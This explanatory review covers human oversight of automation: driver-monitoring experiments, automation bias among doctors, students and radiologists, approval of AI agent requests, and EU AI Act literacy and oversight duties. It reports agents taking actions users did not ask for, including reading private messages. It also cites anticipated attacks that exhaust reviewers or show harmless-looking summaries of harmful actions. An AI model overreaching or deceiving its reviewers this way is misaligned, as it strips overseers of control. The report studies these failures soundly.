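Someone has to know about a miss before anyone can give feedback on it. A car that fails to detect debris can't tell its driver afterwards that they missed it too, and if the car happens to pass safely, nobody may ever know. Feedback is more practical for behaviour the car can measure, such as how long the driver looked away on each trip. Reporting that time would show drivers how their short glances add up, but it wouldn't reveal mind-wandering.

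### Letting the person drive

The Delft experiment also tested the reverse arrangement, with automation monitoring the driver. Another 63 students drove the simulated car themselves while doing the same memory task, 51 of them with an automated backup. The backup could take over the steering and slow the car when an eye tracker recorded that the driver had looked away for three seconds. For about half of the 51, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

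| | Supervising automation | Driving with a backup | Driving without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 26 | 51 | 12 |
| Time classed as visually distracted | 75 percent | 54 percent | 53 percent |
| No apparent attempt to avoid an obstacle | 16 of 52 | 3 of 102 | Not measured |
| Obstacles hit | Not reported | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |

People who had to drive looked away much less than supervisors, and having a backup did not make them look away more. They were also more likely to try to avoid the obstacles, though the size of that difference is uncertain because the researchers measured the two groups differently. They checked steering and braking records for supervisors, but for drivers with a backup they relied on an experimenter's impression of those who hit an obstacle. In five further collisions, nobody had noted whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. Counting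 all five as failures to avoid it would raise that group's total from 3 to 8.

The collisions are a more serious problem. In 19 of the 45, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation. Another 18 came from faults in the prototype. The experiment is therefore good evidence that driving keeps people more attentive than supervising does, but it does not show that this backup made them safer. The simulator was also basic and each drive lasted less than three minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would come to rely on the backup over months.

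When a driver is distracted, it matters whether automation takes control or hands it back. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people change CDs while driving in a simulator. In one condition, the automation took over the steering when they looked away. In another, the automation normally steered but handed control back when they looked away. The car's largest deviation from the centre of its lane was greater in the second condition, and people liked that arrangement less. Switching off automation is a reasonable penalty for not watching, but doing it while the driver is still looking away creates a new danger. Regulation 171 avoids this by requiring a safe stop.

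Many cars already have simpler backups, such as automatic emergency braking. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, note that vehicles with crash-avoidance systems have repeatedly had significantly fewer crashes than vehicles without them. They contrast these systems with partial automation, which carmakers typically design for comfort and convenience. Because this evidence comes from real crashes, it is the strongest reason to take the backup approach seriously. A system that brakes only in an emergency also gives drivers little opportunity to stop driving.

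Drivers would have to give up much of what they buy partial automation for. In the Delft experiment, people with a backup found it harder to maintain their speed than supervisors did. Those who could see the backup's status rated it 3.9 out of 10 when it intervened every time they looked away, and 6.3 when it intervened only when there was actual danger.

Some participants did not know they had a backup and believed they were driving an ordinary car. Hiding the backup made no measurable difference to safety or distraction, but the researchers still expect that drivers would find it harder to misuse a backup they didn't know about. Hiding a backup is the opposite of teaching people about a system, and it would be difficult to keep up in a car that someone owns, because the driver would find out the first time the backup intervened.

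### What training adds to monitoring

If monitoring works, it could make training more useful by keeping drivers attentive more of the time. In the invented example, a very good course on system limits added twice as many catches for drivers who were attentive 80 percent of the time as for those who were attentive 40 percent of the time.

There is a little direct evidence that training can help even when attention is already monitored. Everyone in DeGuzman's experiment had attention monitoring, and the responsibility-focused video still reduced long glances. It is unclear whether the limitation-focused video did too.

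The Volvo trial that Reagan and colleagues describe is harder to interpret. Twenty-nine people drove cars with Pilot Assist for four weeks, and all received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Two groups, whose training emphasised the system's limitations, became more likely to let go of the wheel or use their hands for other things in the second half of the month. The remaining group, whose training emphasised the system's benefits, did these things often from the start. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, this group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time when using partial automation.

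Learning the limits may have delayed the change in behaviour without preventing it. But the groups also used different versions of the software, and the researchers recruited the last group by different criteria. That group had the most insistent reminders, with red symbols and pulsing tones, but these evidently did not make up for whatever else was different.

Drivers also need some knowledge for monitoring to work as intended. Mueller and colleagues report that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including some whose cars use them. Three of the four people whose cars had locked them out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. A driver who thinks a reminder is only about keeping hands on the wheel may nudge the wheel and return to a phone. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to provide free information on the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits and how the car detects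 disengagement. This information could correct such misunderstandings, but drivers who know exactly when a warning will come also know how long they can ignore the road.

Monitoring helps least with drivers who are watching the road but expect the car to act. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track would have passed a gaze check just before impact. They needed to stop expecting the car to avoid the object, and drivers are more likely to learn that from experiencing a similar failure than from another reminder to look up.

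## Does the driving evidence apply to people who check other AI systems?

The driving evidence applies only in part to people who check other AI systems. People who approve an AI agent's actions are somewhat like drivers, because nearly every request is harmless and they seem to check less as they handle more requests. But people who review AI answers one at a time have something to examine in each answer. In experiments, they mostly went wrong by accepting answers that they couldn't check or didn't bother to check.

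### Three kinds of oversight

A driver watches a system continuously and may have only seconds to act. A doctor checking a computer's suggested diagnosis reviews one case at a time, at their own pace. Someone using an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, may have to approve its steps as it works.

| | Watching a car | Reviewing answers | Approving an agent's steps |
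|---|---|---|---|
| Does something prompt each check? | No | Yes | Yes, unless the user has turned requests off |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Usually minutes | As long as the user likes, but the work stops meanwhile |
| Serious errors | Very rare | Rare to common | Rare |
| Long runs without trouble | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| What the person does between errors | Almost nothing | Works on the cases | Clicks through requests or does other work |

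The vigilance decrement should matter least to people who review answers. A doctor whose mind wanders for a minute can go back to the case, but a driver may have hit a stopped lorry by then.

The effect of a long run of good performance probably carries over to people who check other AI systems. Someone who has accepted 200 correct answers has reason to expect the next one to be correct too, much as drivers on the Volvo test track expected the car to avoid the object. If the next answer is wrong and that person trusts it when they could have checked it, their mistake is deferring to the system, which is the usual form of automation bias in this kind of work.

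Some AI products require users both to approve individual actions and to supervise the system as it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Operator, an OpenAI agent that asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator has a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise actively, much as a driver supervises a partly automated car.

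### Trained people who accepted wrong answers

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had added errors to three of the six recommendations.

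The doctors who received faulty recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that trained doctors can still make mistakes. It doesn't show that the training failed, because untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from doctors losing the help of a correct recommendation rather than being misled by a wrong one.

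If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors who got faulty advice made the right first choice in about 62 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. They evidently overcame many of the errors. They had more than 12 minutes for each case, so a brief lapse of attention is unlikely to explain the errors they didn't overcome. Deference and lack of medical knowledge are both more plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

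A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some AI-trained doctors more help at the moment of decision. It again used six cases, three with faulty recommendations. Half of the 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

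A traffic-light rating shows a doctor which recommendation to doubt, which a course given beforehand can't do. But three other language models produced the ratings, so software did part of the checking. The result doesn't show that the doctors became better at finding errors themselves.

### A short lesson for students

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided 36 final-year school students in Estonia into a trained group and a control group. The 19 students in the trained group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The 17 in the control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four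 of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong recommendation | 48.7 percent | 55.9 percent |
| Ignored a correct recommendation | 36.8 percent | 19.1 percent |
| Accepted or rejected correctly overall | 57.2 percent | 62.5 percent |

Only the increase in ignored correct recommendations was statistically significant. The students who read the lesson became more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms), but apparently no better at telling which ones to reject (their sensitivity).

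The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published averages, a rough 95 percent interval for the lesson's effect runs from a 27-point drop to a 13-point rise in the adoption of wrong recommendations. The students who read the lesson also did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others. Puppart and Aru suggest the students may already have known about these limitations.

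Lack of skill explains part of the failure. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong recommendation 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 correct answers.

Other errors needed no mathematical skill to spot. For one puzzle, ChatGPT's working included an object that weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still adopted its answer. Those 19 could probably have noticed the error if they had read the working closely. The students had no time limit, and those who took longer over the wrong recommendations tended to adopt fewer of them.

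### Lessons and knowledge that seemed to help

Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, in which a short warning that an AI model performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't. In an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin were already studying such lessons months before ChatGPT's release, in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

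*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a longer lesson with younger students. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of 116 middle-school students attended a two-hour workshop before using a chatbot for science tasks. They learned why language models make things up or flatter the user, and how to add context to their questions and ask follow-up questions. Fifty-nine percent of the trained students asked follow-up questions, compared with 28 percent of the others. The trained students also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

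The gains were modest, but this workshop taught students practical skills as well as facts. A student who routinely asks follow-up questions may find an error without first suspecting one. The Estonian text also included tips on using ChatGPT, but those students saw fixed screenshots, so they could not ask it follow-up questions.

General distrust seems to be a poor substitute for such habits. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes using AI advice that the researchers made worse as the session went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

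Larger surveys have looked at what people already know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and 16 percent among those with the most.

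Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects it. But they counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate of switching could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

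Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets switched a little over half as often as the young civilians. They also switched nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice was well tested as when told that it was still in training, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

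However, the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they got 77 percent right, while the civilians got 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so the comparison can't show how much the cadets' AI education helped. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

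Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

### Experts who could have known better

Deference is easiest to identify when people can do the task themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

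| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The participants read mammograms for a living, so lack of skill can hardly explain the whole drop, though the harder images may have been too difficult for some of them. They also had no long quiet stretches to wait through, since every mammogram required a decision. Most of the failure looks like deference to the AI. Experience in reading mammograms reduced it considerably, but a course on AI would not provide that experience.

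*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared tutors with people recruited online. Participants judged tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system. In one version of the task, the tutors were wrong on 66 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, and the online recruits on 75.5 percent. People who received no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on those questions.

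Ordinary users also accept wrong answers from AI when they could have found the right ones themselves. In a 2026 experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people who could ask a deliberately unreliable AI model got 9 percent of questions right, compared with 27 percent for people without it. Paying participants for good performance raised AI users' score to 16 percent. More effort evidently helped, but many people still accepted the model's wrong answers.

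In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a modern car fails, so participants had many chances to discover that it was unreliable. Someone who reviews a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases might defer to it even more readily, and would have far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

### Clicking "approve"

Agents ask for permission much more often than they do anything dangerous. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent.

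A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. If 97 of 100 requests are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. To find out whether people check, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

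This decline resembles the ones researchers find in long monitoring tasks, but the testers had to click on every request and probably learned that "approve" was always the right response, which is closer to automation complacency. Most of the failure was also present from the start, since about 83 percent of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the result while replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it has an interest in showing that people check badly. The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to an engineer working on a company's live database. But the testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so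 it is hard to attribute that many misses to lack of skill.

The same users do pay attention to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents. They are likely to have an opinion about a plan, and rejecting it is a normal way to change the work. So their poor record with individual commands doesn't mean they can't supervise the agent at all.

Programmers describe their own checking more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

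Knowing the risks does guide some of this checking. About three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An agent's request can display the word "delete" just when the user needs to remember that deletion is risky, whereas a car that has not detected a stopped lorry gives its driver no such reminder. Teaching users which requests are dangerous may therefore help more than teaching drivers a system's limits, provided that users still read the requests.

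### Approvals that more attention would not fix

An agent's request for approval sometimes lacks the information a user needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had seen a request that did not make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Rereading the request or knowing that agents make mistakes would not tell the user what that code does.

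Other users understand the request and approve it anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried to take 18 actions, all described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was needed for each action allowed 40.3 percent of the actions that overreached.

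The study took about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some people may have wanted the extra help. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent read private messages that the task did not require. The study can't show whether they deferred to the agent's judgement or did not mind it reading the messages.

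Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind of action, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Thinking about the risks in advance did not make these people stricter when the agent asked for approval. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, and its members saw approval requests only when their own rules required them.

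### From approving to watching

Experienced users of Claude Code often stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Anthropic's account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic thinks both changes reflect a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something needs correcting.

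That may be a better use of their attention, and they may have learned from experience where the agent tends to go wrong. But interruptions reflect only the problems that users noticed, a weakness shared by the MIT study of Autopilot drivers. An experienced user who turns off requests also loses the prompt that made this job easier than a driver's. If the user then does other work while the agent runs, nothing signals when a check is needed.

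Someone may also be trying to exploit the inattention of a person supervising AI agents, a risk that drivers seldom face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Measuring how well people check a system is safer in software than on a road. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and treating misses as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. An employer could test a course on AI's weaknesses the same way, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and counting how many planted errors each half catches a month later.

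## Do AI-literacy laws address the right failure?

AI-literacy laws address part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to help their staff understand AI, which can supply missing knowledge. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the Act also has rules on automation bias and on designing systems so that people can oversee them. These rules come closer to what goes wrong in experiments, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and none of the articles on oversight expressly requires an employer to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

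### The literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes the original wording, which required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

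In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this direct duty. Under its draft, the Commission and the member states would only "encourage" organisations to take such measures (William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025)). The Commission wanted to reduce administrative burdens and avoid overlap with other rules on employees' competence, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The European Parliament rejected the removal in March 2026, and the final law follows Parliament's softer version of the duty almost word for word (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

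That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what people already know and where they will use the system. Organisations do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The preamble explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

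Under the old wording, an employer needed some idea of what level of AI literacy was enough and whether its staff had reached it. Now an employer that runs a reasonable course has probably complied, even if its staff learn little. Neither version deals directly with attention, and someone who knows a great deal about AI can still approve its hundredth suggestion without reading it.

Official advice leaves the content of training open. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, suggests starting with the basics and history of AI, then covering the technology and risks of the systems in use, and then training people for their own roles. Its suggested topics do not include fatigue, workload or automation bias, although an employer could add them. The regulator requires no certificate, but recommends keeping records and evaluating the training regularly. It warns that a lack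 of AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

### Extra duties for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Commission has estimated that they make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market.

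The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the full text of the Act's rules on human oversight of these systems. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 4(a), a provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it properly, including for unexpected performance. Under paragraph 4(b), the provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

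Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (paragraph 2, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*). Paragraph 3 lets them organise their own resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time for each decision.

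The 2026 amendment postponed these provisions without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without any duty under Article 14 or 26.

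This weakens the Commission's argument about overlap. As of December 2026, the separate duties on overseers' competence have not begun to apply, and they will never cover systems that aren't high-risk. For example, the literacy duty will usually be the only one that applies when an office worker checks a chatbot's summaries of ordinary documents.

### Drivers and China's training guidance

The EU's literacy duty does not cover private motorists, because someone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk AI built into cars, vehicle law applies in place of nearly all of the Act. One such law, UN Regulation 171, already requires carmakers to inform drivers of a Level 2 system's limits. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, such sector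 laws are expected to eventually incorporate requirements like those in Article 14, so a version of that article's rule on automation bias may one day apply to cars.

China has asked more of carmakers. Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* that in 2025, after several fatal crashes involving driving automation, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines on training people to use Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Citing the China Road Traffic Safety Association, they say the guidelines mandate "robust user-training programs". They don't explain what the training must contain or what happens to a carmaker that fails to provide it. The official advice they describe from the United States and Britain recommends driver education but doesn't require it.

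A duty to train drivers could mean a short video at the dealership or an hour in a simulator, and their effects may differ greatly. Wang and colleagues tested three courses on 48 new drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. One gave only basic instructions. Another added lessons on crashes, system limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities, and the third also included practice in taking over. Drivers who took either of the longer courses looked back at the road and took over sooner than those given only basic instructions. The course with practice also reduced glances of more than two seconds away from the road.

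This is encouraging evidence for training that includes practice. But these drivers were responding to a Level 3 car's warning to take over, so the experiment can't show whether the courses would help a Level 2 driver notice a failure that comes without a warning. It also tested only 16 people on each course.

### The objection that the law supplies facts

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of where people direct their attention. Tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and accountability for decisions all affect it. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the organisation using the system controls the workload. Yet Article 14, which binds providers, mentions automation bias, while Article 26, which binds the organisations using the systems, does not.

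Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat paragraph 4(b) as a duty to notify. A provider might consider that duty met after adding a sentence to the manual saying that people tend to trust computers too much.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of inattention than for others. A reminder might help a recruiter who carefully studies an AI system's ranking of job applicants but never opens the applications, because this recruiter is paying attention to the wrong thing. It will do little for a recruiter who is daydreaming. This fits the experiments in which training about automation bias helped students resist wrong instructions but didn't help them notice unreported faults, though airline crews showed no detectable benefit from training.

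In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He adds that the policies create a false sense of security and reduce the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for the harm algorithms do.

Unreliable overseers can still catch some errors, as the AI-trained doctors did, but Green's point about false security can still hold when they do. Suppose an AI system gets 5 percent of cases wrong and a trained reviewer catches 40 percent of its errors without adding any. The final error rate is 3 percent. If the employer relies on the reviewer to justify buying a cheaper system that gets 10 percent of cases wrong, the final rate is 6 percent, which is higher than the better system's 5 percent with no reviewer.

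A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, points out that better systems are harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems. Paragraph 4(b) of Article 14 explicitly names over-reliance, so the post is too harsh in saying that the article does not acknowledge this problem. Its criticism that the article offers no remedy beyond awareness is fairer, though it overlooks the general duty to design systems for effective oversight.

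### What defenders of these laws can reply

Literacy training can also reach the people who decide how others work. A manager who learns that reviewers check less as they handle more requests might give them fewer cases, or decide not to use AI for a task that nobody can check properly. Either decision could improve attention without relying on overseers to notice their own lapses. This may be the best argument for Article 4, since its definition of literacy includes making an informed deployment of AI. But the duty may not cover an executive who never uses the system, because the article refers to people "dealing with the operation and use" of AI. It also doesn't oblige managers to act on what they learn, and even well-trained reviewers have only two minutes per file if a manager assigns them 240 files in an eight-hour day.

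Overseers also need knowledge to recognise an error once they are looking at it, but much of this is knowledge of the work itself, which helped the very experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions. Article 26 is more useful here than Article 4 if authorities read "necessary competence" as including skill at the task.

A third reply is that Article 14 regulates the AI system as well as the person overseeing it. Its requirement of effective oversight could support measures that don't depend on people remembering their training. For instance, a provider could hide the AI's recommendation until reviewers had recorded their own. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" sets the legal standard, so a provider must assess whether its measures to raise awareness work. If courts accept that reading, a warning in the manual won't be enough to comply.

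The Act's most concrete safeguard of this kind applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate checks matter because students who worked in pairs in the automation-bias experiments missed as much as those who worked alone. But the second person may still check less carefully if they know the first has confirmed the match. The rule also exempts police, border, migration and asylum work where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those settings can have very serious consequences.

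Finally, defenders can say that nobody claims training is enough. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warns that relying on a system's instructions, or asking staff to read them, "might be ineffective and insufficient". While the Act was being drafted, Parliament called for safety by design alongside oversight based on appropriate training. This answers the charge that lawmakers think a course cures inattention. It doesn't help with the 85 to 95 percent of AI systems that the Commission expected to fall outside the high-risk rules, for which a course may be all that an employer provides. The economist Johannes Walter also says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight itself as "a panacea".

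### Which failures could each duty prevent?

People who oversee AI at work can also miss a failure in these four ways. The table gives a judgement of what each duty could do, based on the experiments rather than on any study of the law's effects.

| Why the overseer misses the error | Literacy (Article 4) | Understanding limits (Article 14(4)(a)) | Awareness of bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Competence and support (Article 26(2)) |
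|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the system can fail this way | Helps if the training is specific | Helps directly | Helps little | Helps directly |
| Knows, but chooses not to check | May help | Helps little | May help | Depends on workload |
| Means to check, but the mind wanders | Helps little | Helps little | Helps little | May help, through breaks |
| Looks, but expects the system to be right | Helps little | May help | May help when an output prompts a check | May help, through skill at the task |

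The duties most directly address an overseer's lack of knowledge, and none deals directly with mind-wandering. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could include breaks and shorter shifts, but an employer could also read it as access to a help desk. The general design duty in Article 14 could help with all four failures, depending on what the provider builds.

For many high-risk systems, weak protection against mind-wandering may matter less than it would in a car, because people who review job applications or loan decisions can usually go back over a case. They are more likely to err by deferring to the system, a mistake that paragraph 4(b) names. The Act therefore identifies an important failure, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy.

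Paragraph 4(b) leaves room for something stronger, because it requires that overseers be able to "remain" aware. A single course may not achieve that, just as the extra wariness from DeGuzman's video about system limits did not last. Laux and Ruschemeier mention methods that reformers have proposed against racial and gender bias in American courts, including on-screen reminders during work, a slower pace and simpler tasks. These could keep overseers aware of automation bias as they work, although people may learn to click past a reminder that always looks the same.

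Some systems may escape Article 14 because a human reviews their output, even though automation bias undermines that review. A provider can judge that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewer may defer to the system anyway. The provider must document its judgement, and the authorities can ask to see the documentation, but they do not have to approve the judgement before the system goes on sale.

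### What would a duty to maintain attention have to specify?

Regulation 171 can set deadlines for warning drivers because a car can measure how long they look away. For someone reviewing loan applications, a better measure than gaze would be how many errors they catch, including errors the employer planted. The law would then have to specify a required catch rate, how many planted errors are enough to measure it, and what must happen when reviewers fall short.

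Suppose that the law requires reviewers to catch 80 percent of planted errors. Chance has a large effect on a short test.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of passing with 10 planted errors | Chance of passing with 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 17 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 90 percent | 93 percent | 99 percent |

With only 10 planted errors, about one in six of the poor reviewers would pass. Fifty errors would separate the two groups much better, but the test would take longer. If an employer planted one error in every 100 files and a reviewer handled 50 files a day, it would take 100 working days. Pooling the results of several reviewers would be quicker and would show whether the arrangement works, but it wouldn't show which reviewers need help.

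The test must also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, or they could pass by rejecting everything. The Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust a good system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this omission may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy, even if that means accepting some human error. They warn that overcorrection also harms the organisation and the people whose cases it decides.

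Planted errors work only where everyone agrees on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system treats results as potentially unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the test. But the difference is one person, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. If the overseer accepts it, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether automation bias was the reason.

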